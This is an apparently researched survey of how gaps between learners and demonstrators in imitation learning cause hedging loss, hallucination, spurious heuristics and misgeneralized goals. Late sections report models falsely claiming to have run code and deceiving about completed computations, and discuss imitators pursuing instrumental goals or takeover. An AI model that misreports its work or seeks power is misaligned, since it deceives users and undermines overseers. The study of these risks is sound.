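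Kim, Luo and colleagues penalized doubt words directly to isolate their effect. They trained the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct final answers, but overrode the reward signal so that every doubt word counted as a bad choice, even in a correct attempt. Responses became shorter and scores fell, though less than when the model imitated a teacher that had the solution. Suppressing these words therefore does damage by itself, but not necessarily because it hides uncertainty. "Wait" and "check" usually introduce a second look at a step, so a model that avoids them probably also checks its work less. Losing those checks may hurt a learner short of computation more than no longer expressing doubt.

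In one of their examples, an AIME problem asks how many ways there are to fill a 2 × 3 grid with digits under two conditions. A model distilled from a teacher that had the solution correctly derived that the digits in each column must add up to 9 and that the top row must add up to 8. It then multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 for the three columns and answered 1,000, without applying the condition on the row. The model trained with GRPO applied that condition and, after repeatedly checking its work, reached the correct answer, 45.

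### Where the damage was smaller

The grid example comes from on-policy self-distillation, in which the student writes an attempt and a teacher, a copy of the same model that sees the solution, supplies probabilities for each next token. This cut the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 by about 40%. The drop was 46% for Qwen3-1.7B but only 12% for Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. With that mode off, Qwen3-8B fell from 25% to 23% on AIME 2024 and rose from 67% to 73% on AMC 2023. Showing the teacher only the final write-up also reduced the harm.

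In chemistry, self-distillation raised accuracy faster than GRPO and shortened the responses. Kim, Luo and colleagues note that the chemistry questions came in only six types, so a student could learn a fixed way to handle each. They tested this by varying the number of mathematics problems in the training set. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On unfamiliar problems, the student did worst after training on the smallest sets. The student therefore has no need for doubt when new questions are similar enough to old ones that it knows what to do.

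Like other cases of hindsight, these experiments fall between an information gap and a computation gap, because the teacher read the result of computation already done but used no more computation than the student.

### How a student can become more certain

The theorem implies that a learner averaging over hidden contexts should be at least as uncertain as its demonstrator, but the learner can still become more certain than it was before training, as these students did. Kim, Luo and colleagues measured the 7-billion-parameter model's entropy per token at 0.385 when it worked unaided and 0.218 when it could see the solution. On-policy self-distillation lowered the student's entropy from 0.378 to 0.248, which is still above the teacher's 0.218, although the figures come from different sets of text.

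A student can stop expressing doubt while still being unsure of the answer. Suppose, for example, that four approaches to a problem look equally good to the student, and the teacher knows which one works.

| | Each approach | "Wait" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 17.5% | 30% | 1.58 |
| Teacher | 99% for the right one | 1% | 0.06 |
| Average that the student should copy | 24.75% | 1% | 1.43 |

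The teacher rarely writes "wait" whichever approach is right, so the average gives "wait" almost no probability. The student has stopped expressing doubt without getting any better at identifying which approach works. Its entropy lies between the teacher's and its own starting value. The real student's entropy also ended between the two, but much closer to the teacher's.

That explains the wording, but the answers can also become too uniform. In *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, Jukić and Titov (2026) sampled 16 solutions to each problem from models distilled from a teacher that could see the solution. After training with forward divergence, at least three quarters of the samples often gave the same wrong answer. Among problems where more than 60% of the samples agreed, the majority answer's accuracy fell from 53% to 43% as agreement increased, whereas a calibrated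 learner's accuracy would have risen.

The direction of the divergence is an obvious possible cause of confident guessing, because training with the reverse divergence exaggerates how strongly the evidence favors one answer over another. Jukić and Titov compared several losses on Qwen3-8B.

| Training loss | New problems from the training source | Other mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.4% | 51.9% |
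| Forward divergence | 84.1% | 43.8% |
| Reverse divergence | 81.8% | 44.4% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 80.7% | 51.8% |

Forward and reverse training did about equally badly on the other benchmarks, so direction alone cannot be the cause. But forward training did harm even when the teacher was given only a small part of the solution, while reverse training did harm only once the teacher was given about half. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise that compares each distribution with their midpoint, looks safe in this table, but Kim, Luo and colleagues also used it and their students' scores still fell sharply.

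The table's columns suggest a better explanation. The theorem describes a student's best policy on problems like those it trained on. Since a problem determines its solution, a capable student can learn to be both right and certain on such problems, and accuracy there did rise by about 20 points. On less familiar problems, the student seems to stay certain even though it lacks the competence. If so, confident guessing is a failure to generalize that results from imitation, and the loss function does not correct it because those problems are not in the training data. No experiment has isolated this cause.

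Training on the student's own attempts can strengthen the effect, because the teacher gives feedback only on text the student generates. Once the student stops generating "wait", it rarely produces the passages in which it would have changed course, so the teacher rarely gives feedback on them. Kim, Luo and colleagues also found that scores fell further when the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's, since each model then made the other more confident.

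Some of the change in style may not come from the teacher having seen the solution. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) paired Qwen3 students and teachers running in different modes. When a teacher with its reasoning mode off trained a student with the mode on, the student's average score fell from 53.5% to 36.6% and its responses became 26% shorter. In the opposite pairing, the student wrote "wait" more often, and its score in reasoning mode was about 56% whether or not the teacher had seen the solution. The student was evidently copying the teacher's writing style. When the modes matched, students lost only 2.8 points and wrote longer responses, in contrast to Kim, Luo and colleagues' results. Li, Xue and colleagues trained on attempts of at most 1,024 tokens, compared with 20,480 for Kim, Luo and colleagues, which may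 account for part of the difference.

### Training on facts the model does not know

Factual questions offer another test, because experimenters can check what a model knew before they trained it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, cite Gao among the sources of a common conjecture: training a model to state facts it does not know teaches it to make facts up. They trained Google's PaLM 2-S on mixtures of known and unknown facts, counting a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in many attempts with varied prompts. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and they did no harm if training stopped early. As it eventually absorbed them, it began to get other questions wrong. A simple formula fits its test accuracy in percent:

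$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. After long training on unknown facts alone, the model answered only 56% of the questions it had known best, down from 96% at the early stopping point.

Gekhman and colleagues measured errors on questions that the model could already answer, while Gao's argument is about questions it cannot answer. Their result looks like Gao's prediction, but forgetting could explain it as well as a habit of confident guessing could.

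*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports strong evidence for forgetting. The researchers taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B which countries various invented places belong to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If the model were learning to bluff, both sets should do equal harm, since both require it to state facts it had no basis for. With a million new facts, realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, while codes lowered it by at most 4. In another experiment, with 10,000 facts, the damage grew steadily as the invented names became more like real ones.

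| Invented names | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|
| Random codes | 2.1 points |
| Two parts of the name replaced by code | 3.8 points |
| One part replaced | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. Consistent with this, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) had earlier reported that learning new facts can make the newly learned answers more probable even in unrelated contexts. Interference removes much of the support that training on unknown facts seemed to give Gao's argument, but it doesn't establish how a model responds to questions it has never been able to answer.

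Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested that directly with Llama 2 7B. They reasoned that a model can reduce its loss on examples it cannot understand by learning one blind guess for all of them:

$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}\big(P(y), s_i\big)$$

where $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$. Under log loss, this is the average of the answers to all the unfamiliar questions, in other words a mixture optimum. In a multiple-choice test, they arranged the training set so that the answer to an unfamiliar question was always B or C, equally often. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions moved toward 50% B and 50% C, whichever answer was right.

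A trivia experiment compared three models trained on different labels. The first was trained on the true answer to every question, and it made more errors as new questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it said so more often as new questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions, and its refusals did not depend on familiarity. The models could therefore distinguish familiar from unfamiliar questions well enough to act on the difference, but only the second model's labels taught it to admit ignorance when a question was unfamiliar. So a demonstrator's "I don't know" would be of little help unless it was about questions unfamiliar to the learner.

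This is the clearest experimental support for Gao's argument, but it concerns an information gap, since thinking longer doesn't reveal an obscure date. The nearest evidence for a computation gap is the multiplication experiment in which GPT-2 Small learned from answers alone and got 1% of five-digit products right. Its training data contained only correct products, so it had no examples of declining to answer. That fits Gao's account, though nobody has repeated the trivia test with arithmetic problems and measured whether the model would indicate that a problem was too hard.

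### Grading that rewards guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a rival explanation for why the guessing persists. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore scores $p$ on average, which is better than zero even when $p$ is the multiplication learner's one in 100,000. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. If developers select and train models on such scores, they will get models that guess, regardless of who the demonstrator was.

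The incentive changes if a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then has a positive expected score only when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > t$$

With a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. Kang and colleagues observed this effect when they gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed at unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but increasingly declined them when abstaining scored 0. Gao had expected reinforcement learning to restore calibration because overconfidence lowers reward, but that holds only if a wrong answer scores lower than abstaining.

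The grading account concerns what happens after pretraining. For pretraining itself, Kalai and colleagues agree with Gao that imitation is enough to produce errors. They show that a model which generates valid text can also classify statements as valid or invalid, so errors in classification imply errors in generation. For questions with $C$ options and one right answer,

$$\text{error rate} \ge 2\Big(1 - \frac{1}{C}\Big)\,\mathrm{opt}$$

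where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest error rate that any model in the class can reach when it tries to separate right answers from wrong ones. If even the best available network misjudges 30% of candidate answers to four-option questions, it must get at least 45% of the questions wrong. The bound makes no distinction between a missing fact and a missing computation, so it applies to a network that is too shallow for the task.

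"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example of a weak model that comes close to a computation gap. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the prompt told it to answer only if it knew. DeepSeek-R1, which can spell out the word before it answers, reliably finds the single D. V3 reads the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", so it has to recall the letters in each chunk before it can count them. Since the prompt contains the whole word, a model can close the gap by writing out the steps.

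Kalai and colleagues also point to GPT-4, whose probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated after pretraining, when it had mostly imitated text, and less so after reinforcement learning. The theory of log loss predicts the good calibration after pretraining. The two explanations for guessing, imitation and grading, are compatible. Kang and colleagues produced blind guesses by supervised training alone, without any test that rewarded them, and a grader that doesn't penalize wrong answers would encourage guessing even in a model that had never imitated anyone.

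### Claims to have run code

Some models describe work they have not done. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often wrote that it had run code, though it had no tool for doing so. Imitation could produce such claims. People who write "I ran this and got 17" have usually run the program, but a learner that copies the sentence without being able to run the program has to make up the number.

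But o3 was also trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, according to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini. A grader that checks only final answers would reward a lucky guess even if the model gave a false account of where the number came from. We therefore can't tell from the claims how much of the problem comes from imitation.

Brendan Halstead and Alek Westover describe a case closer to a pure computation gap. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini a piece of code, asked for its result and insisted that the model carry out the algorithm exactly as written. The code determines the result, so the model lacks only the capacity to perform the steps. Halstead and Westover report that models sometimes falsely claim to have completed such tasks, and they read o3-mini's chain of thought as evidence of intentional deception. They suggest that this deception may result from deliberative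 alignment, in which OpenAI trains models to reason about its policies before answering, though they also consider other explanations.

If their reading is right, Gao's argument does not cover this case. A learner that fills in a missing value and then acts as if it had observed it has no separate record of having guessed, whereas a model whose reasoning acknowledges that it skipped the steps has a record that contradicts its answer. The computation gap still contributes to the false claim, because a model that could run the algorithm would have no skipped steps to hide.

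## Does the gap produce spurious heuristics?

When a learner cannot run the demonstrator's procedure, training still rewards it for using any easily computed feature of the input that helps predict the answer. Suppose the procedure is a search that picks each of two moves half the time. If some feature of the board agrees with the search in 90% of training positions, giving the feature's move 90% probability lowers the learner's average loss from 0.693 nats to 0.325. If the agreement then drops to 50% in a new kind of position, a learner that still gives that move 90% probability has an average loss of 1.20 nats, compared with 0.693 if it ignored the feature.

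Many heuristics of this kind are sound. Counting the pieces, for example, is a rough guide to who is winning in most chess positions. A heuristic is spurious if it predicts the demonstrator's answers in the training data for a reason that no longer holds when the learner acts.

### Braking because the brake light is on

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. A driver who is braking in one image is usually still braking in the next, so the network learns to brake only when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it never starts braking.

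The mistake barely raises the training loss. Suppose the recording has ten images per second and the driver brakes once a minute for two seconds. The rule "do what the light shows" is then wrong on only two of every 600 images, the one where the driver starts to brake and the one where the driver stops. It is 99.7% accurate, yet a car that follows it never starts braking. The network has learned $P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light})$, which is high. It should have learned $P(\text{brake} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{light}))$, the probability that the driver would brake if someone else switched the light on. The light would not affect the driver's decision in that case.

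The car is only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also trained networks on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They showed some of the networks the demonstrator's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Those networks either needed many more demonstrations to match the others' performance or never matched it. In Pong, they predicted held-out demonstrations better than the others but played worse.

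De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier results by Wang and colleagues on driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that also saw the car's past positions had a lower error on held-out demonstrations (0.834 versus 0.989). But it needed more interventions on average (2.9 versus 1.3) and had more collisions (6.5 versus 3.4), although the collision counts varied widely. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls repeating the previous action in this way the copycat problem and describes it as widespread.

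Recordings alone may not show which features the demonstrator used. De Haan and colleagues therefore trained one network to work with any subset of the features, let it act with different subsets and kept the subset that earned the most reward. On the two control tasks, this method identified the true causes within tens of episodes.

These experiments do not show that a computation gap causes the confusion. Networks of the same design performed well once the misleading feature was removed, so they could compute the true rule. They learned the shortcut because it was easier to learn or fitted slightly better. A gap would make the problem worse. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden variable that causes both the braking and the light. For a network too small to recognize a pedestrian, even one in plain view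 is effectively hidden. Hiding the light would stop this network from relying on it, but the network still could not learn to brake for pedestrians.

### A path with one hard step

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task in which the demonstrator has to look ahead before writing anything. Several branches of equal length lead away from a central node. The learner gets a shuffled list of links and has to write the path from the center to the end of one particular branch. Suppose the branches are:

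- 12 → 7 → 25 → 31
- 12 → 40 → 3 → 18
- 12 → 9 → 22 → 5

If the goal is 31, the answer is 12, 7, 25, 31. Once 7 is written, each later node is easy to find, because only one link starts at the node before it. The step from 12 to 7 is hard, because three links start at 12. To choose correctly, the demonstrator has to trace the path back from 31 to 25 to 7 before writing the first step.

During training, the learner predicts each node given the correct earlier nodes. It can therefore predict every node except the first by looking up a single link, but it can only guess the first. With five branches, the best guess has a loss of $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats and is right 20% of the time. The rest of the path follows from the first node, so the learner also gets 20% of whole paths right.

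Bachmann and Nagarajan found this result in a small transformer, in the pretrained GPT-2 Large and in Mamba, which has a different architecture. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs until it fitted them perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, accuracy was about one divided by the number of branches. When they supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not the goal was there. They call the lookup rule the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

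The trace back from the goal is a short chain of lookups, which these networks can easily represent but have difficulty learning from the first node alone. A chain with even one wrong lookup does no better than guessing, as with parity. If the learner has to pick the right operation out of ten at each of four steps, only one of the $10^4$ combinations does better than guessing.

Two changes to the training helped. In the first, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the earlier nodes in the learner's input with a meaningless token, so the learner could not look up each node from the one before it. This worked on some of the easier graphs, where the models learned the nodes nearest the goal first, but in most cases they could not fit even the training data. In the second, the models wrote the path backward from the goal. Every step was then a simple lookup, and even models trained from scratch could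 solve the task.

### What later work changed

Later work supports only part of Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, trained models to predict only the first node. These models failed in all 11 runs at every number of branches tested, even though they had no earlier nodes to copy from. The lookup rule therefore harms learning indirectly, by using up the training signal from the later nodes, which could have taught the model parts of the chain.

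In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) then showed that ordinary next-token training can succeed after small changes, such as hiding some of the earlier nodes at random. With those nodes hidden, the model sometimes has to predict a node from two or three links away, which is an easier version of the full problem. Such methods worked on small graphs but worked less well as the graphs grew.

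Other researchers have changed what the model predicts:

- *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserts a later stretch of the path into the training text as a subgoal. The model can then solve graphs with two branches of length ten by writing its own subgoal first.
- *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trains the model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear. It was the only method tested there with perfect accuracy on five branches of length five, where predicting several tokens at once failed.
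- *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains the model to predict its own next internal state, and solved close to 100% of the graphs of every shape tested.

In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) gave the learner more computation instead. Their model feeds its internal states back into itself for several steps before it outputs a difficult token. It did much better than ordinary models on mazes and Sudoku.

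The best evidence on the role of computation comes from Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*. They trained models to name only the first node, and each model saw graphs of a single depth. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters first learned to name any node next to the center, which is no better than chance. It then either learned to trace the whole path back from the goal or started to memorize the training graphs. It learned to trace the path when the answer required three steps of look-ahead but not when it required four, even with extra layers. The network and the kind of data were the same in both cases, so the amount of computation behind the answer determined whether the learner found the rule or stayed with the heuristic.

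Larger models could look only a little further ahead. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to look five steps ahead, and GPT-5.4 managed seven from examples in its prompt. The newest models can probably look further, since GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at multi-hop questions. The limit was mainly on what models could discover during training. Models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step problems, but models trained on six, seven or eight steps never beat chance. When Xu and colleagues let a model write out the trace, it learned to solve twenty-step problems in 20 training updates.

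### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Heuristics can also combine to produce correct answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and three other language models solve problems such as 226 − 68 in one pass. They found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range a more likely output. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number.

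Several rules of this kind can together give an answer that no single one gives. The range from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. A rule about last digits would reduce these to 158, 168 and 178, and a second, overlapping range could leave only 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They could match 91% of the most important neurons to such a rule. Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems.

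On average, more rules applied to the problems the models got wrong than to those they got right, so a shortage of rules did not cause the mistakes. But the rules' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems they got wrong. The method therefore never visibly breaks down, because one number always ends up with the most support, whether or not it is correct.

These heuristics are approximate but not spurious, since a rule about last digits follows from how subtraction works and holds for every pair of numbers. A lack of computation doesn't explain them either, because a network can subtract three-digit numbers exactly in one pass. How the models tokenize numbers may matter more. Llama 3 8B represents every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input doesn't contain the separate digits that the school method needs. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models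 that tokenize numbers digit by digit might work differently.

### Chess positions unlike the training data

Chess is a better test of the gap, because a network that copies Stockfish in one pass cannot repeat the engine's search. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's best move, using nearly the same data as Ruoss and colleagues. They removed from the training data every position in which a side had more pieces of one kind than it starts with, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same color. They then tested the network on such positions and on stranger ones.

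| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unusual pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same color | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

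The last column may overstate how much the network's skill falls as positions become less familiar, because agreement with Stockfish also depends on how many good moves there are. If two moves are equally good, a perfect player matches the engine's choice only half the time, and a player with three queens may have a dozen ways to win. The 56.3% is also better than it looks, because even on ordinary positions the newer version of Stockfish used for the test agreed with the older version's labels only 63% of the time.

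Puzzles avoid this problem because they usually have only one good move. On puzzles, the network's agreement fell by 2.8 points when the pieces were unusual. With 1,000 puzzles of each kind, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The network may still play worse in ordinary positions with extra pieces. On boards with at least ten legal moves, its choice was among Stockfish's top ten only 43% of the time.

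In the shuffled starting positions, the network's move was among the top ten 89% of the time. That is only slightly better than the 83% expected from picking at random among the realistic opening moves, which Mészáros and colleagues estimate number only about 12. On the boards full of knights, the network probably did little better than chance. Its move matched the engine's 2.0% of the time and was in the engine's top ten 13.8% of the time. If such a board has 80 legal moves, the corresponding rates for a random choice are 1.3% and 12.5%.

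Mészáros and colleagues read the results as evidence of compositional generalization, the ability to combine known rules in new ways. The network had never seen a side with three queens, yet it almost always moved them legally, so it seems to have learned how a queen moves rather than which positions allow which moves. All four of its illegal moves in the unusual puzzles involved a pinned piece, one that cannot move without exposing its own king. There were 342 puzzles with a pinned piece, so the network usually handled pins correctly.

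Good strategy carried over less well to Chess960. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network scored 61% in standard chess and 36% in Chess960, even though full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games. The opponents search the same way in both variants, so most of the drop probably comes from the network. The network also seems to rely on habit in the opening, since from 959 shuffled starts it advanced one of the same two pawns two squares 72% of the time, compared with 28% for Stockfish.

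A computation gap would produce this split between legality and strategy. The rules of movement take little computation to apply, so the network could learn them almost exactly. The best move comes from a search the network cannot run, so it has to use heuristics, which fit the positions it trained on.

### Look-ahead inside the network

The network may use more than heuristics. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela's network, which learned to imitate Leela's own search. In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook then gives checkmate. They asked whether the network represents the rook move before it chooses the knight move.

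They replaced the network's internal values for one square at a time with values from a slightly altered position. Doing this in one of the middle layers for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. For the most influential unrelated square, the effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%. They also found a connection that carries information from the second move's square back to the first's. A simple classifier could predict the player's second move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy.

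This shows that look-ahead exists in the network but not how often the network depends on it. Jenner and colleagues kept about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, choosing those that Leela's network solved and a weaker one did not, because these were the most likely to need look-ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that its look-ahead varies greatly from position to position.

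Even when look-ahead finds the right move, a heuristic can override it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the network's top-ranked move after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of them. The network usually played a quiet move instead, although the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were still present.

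Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. They adjusted the network's internal values so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The preference for safety is probably not the whole explanation, because with the same adjustment the network also solved a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward attacking moves, so any push toward attack should help.

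The preference is useful in normal games. Most of the overruling happens in the last layer, which also adds about 600 Elo points to the network's playing strength. The demonstrator, Leela's training search, did not teach the mistake. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the overruled puzzles, it gave 93% of its visits to the right move. Such positions were probably too rare in training to correct the heuristic. The network had already computed the right move, so a lack of computation cannot be the full explanation.

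### Why the learner gives no sign

Developers normally check a cloned policy on demonstrations they kept out of training. A spurious heuristic passes this check because the correlation it relies on also holds in them. The outputs do not reveal it either. On a wrong branch of the path-star graph, every node still has only one successor, so the model can write the rest of the path with near certainty. Patel's model stated its verdicts just as definitely when they did not follow from the arithmetic on the same line.

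The experiments exposed these heuristics by breaking the correlation, for instance by supplying a wrong first node. A rule about last digits still works after such changes because it follows from how subtraction works, whereas a preference for safe moves works only while winning sacrifices are rare. But a tester has to suspect a correlation before breaking it, and the answers found by a long search may correlate with many features that nobody has thought to vary.

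## Does the gap produce misgeneralized goals?

A misgeneralized goal is more dangerous than a spurious heuristic because the learner uses its skill to pursue the wrong goal. A delivery robot that has learned to turn left at the post office follows a spurious heuristic, and it gets lost when the street closes. Another robot has a misgeneralized goal because it has learned to reach the post office when its owner wanted it to reach the house next door. When the street closes, it finds another route and delivers the parcel to the wrong place.

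### Krueger's argument

The AI researcher Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that copying a planner could produce such a goal. His argument has two premises:

1. A flexible model that prefers simple explanations and learns to imitate human decisions should come to approximate the process behind them, which includes planning. A planner is a compact explanation, because one procedure and one goal cover cases that would otherwise need a long list of situations and responses.
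2. The model will not learn exactly the right process.

The model might therefore learn a planning process with different aims. This planner would probably also pursue instrumental goals, which are subgoals that help with almost any aim, such as gaining resources. In Krueger's example, a person plans over a limited period or is satisfied with a limited amount of something, and the model learns to plan without the limit. He applies the argument to any demonstrator that plans over a long horizon, human or not.

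Krueger was unsure how much this matters and listed three caveats. People may act on context the model lacks, so its solution could be very different from theirs. The errors in the copy may be harmless. Developers could also choose models that cannot plan.

Data can override a learner's preference for simplicity. Suppose that leaving out the time limit makes the description of the planner 10 bits shorter, so that a learner initially favors the unlimited planner by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, to 1. Suppose also that some records show the person turning down an investment that pays off only after the limit, and that each explanation assigns a probability of 99% to the choice it predicts. Each such record shifts the odds by a factor of 99 toward the limited planner, so two are enough to reverse them. But if the planners agree on every recorded choice, more data of this kind won't correct the mistake.

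Krueger later called a similar objection very good, but he doubted that deep networks learn like ideal statisticians. He pictured training as a series of sudden insights, each followed by corrections. A model might learn to plan in one of these insights, and learn only afterwards that people plan over short periods, with particular habits and restrictions. Until then, it would plan without those restrictions. A computation gap could make part of this stage permanent. Applying a rule such as "stop after ten steps" takes little computation, but noticing that a plan would betray someone's trust may take more than the learner has.

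### Would a takeover be a bad imitation?

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator would very probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept its extinction if they had such control. A model that gained control and accepted extinction would be easy to tell from a human, but training pushes the model to be indistinguishable from one.

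They take Krueger to mean that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would". In their view, a model smart enough to take over the world would also be smart enough to tell human plans from optimal ones. Even if some recorded actions happened to be optimal, the model would have to explain the whole dataset, and "people act like people, except in these three situations" is a clumsy explanation. People also don't optimize without limit. They may agonize for hours over a paper's wording, but they don't seize the world's resources to make it good. An advanced learner should find any small change to the model that would fit the data better.

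This is a strong reply to the idea of a model that mistakes people for perfect optimizers, but a weaker one to the idea of a planner that lacks one human limit and acts differently from people only in situations missing from the data.

In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a critic accepted the conclusion but objected that no one has taken control of humanity because no one could, so history is weak evidence of what people would do with that power. A defender replied that extra wealth matters less to people as they get richer, and that few would want ten trillion dollars without the broad consent of others. The critic said he would be surprised if fewer than a tenth of people would take it. He expected imitators to be safe because they would be weak, but thought weakness was a poor long-term guarantee of safety.

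A computation gap changes both defenses. A learner that falls far short of the demonstrator may imitate it poorly, but is probably also too weak to take over anything. It could still cause lesser harms. For example, a model that copies a skilled negotiator might learn to pursue signed contracts instead of good ones, and training would penalize this only if the data contained deals worth refusing. Pressure to resemble the demonstrator does not always help either. For the block-stacking robot, the closest available imitation was to fail every time.

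Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a formal safety result for an imitator that can ask for help. It keeps a set $\Pi_h$ of models of the demonstrator that are still plausible after the history $h$, and takes each action $a$ with the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

$$\pi^i(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi' \in \Pi_h} \pi'(a \mid h)$$

The imitator lets the demonstrator choose with the remaining probability. If one plausible model gives an action 60% and another gives it 10%, the imitator takes that action on its own only 10% of the time. Events that would be unlikely if the demonstrator were acting then stay unlikely when the imitator acts. In a small simulation, an imitator recommended restaurants to clients who left if the choices stopped matching their tastes. It deferred to the demonstrator about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client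 left in any of 20 runs.

The proof assumes that the demonstrator's policy is among the imitator's candidates. A computation gap breaks this assumption. If every candidate is too shallow to find the demonstrator's action, they can all choose the same wrong action, and then no disagreement prompts the imitator to query the demonstrator.

Even an ideal imitator cannot rule out every strange goal. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers the hypothesis that the demonstrator will behave normally until some event that has never happened, and then pursue a simple goal as effectively as possible. This hypothesis fits the demonstrator's past behavior perfectly. If the added part about the event and the goal takes 20 bits to describe, the imitator still gives the hypothesis at least about a millionth of the weight it gives the ordinary explanation.

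An imitator with no further training would almost never follow the strange goal. But developers often train an imitator further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from its original behavior. The penalty for adopting the strange goal would be only about 20 bits over the system's whole life. When Cohen, Bengio and colleagues trained the open model Mixtral-8x7B this way, the resulting behavior was bad but not catastrophic, and it exploited the fact that the original model rarely gave simple behavior a very low probability. Pure imitation may therefore be safer than imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

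### Planning in order to imitate

Christiano distinguishes between optimization that results from imitating someone and optimization that produces the imitation. A model might plan because it imitates a person who plans, and its aims would then be a more or less accurate copy of that person's. Or it might plan how best to predict the person, using the person's aims only as information for its predictions.

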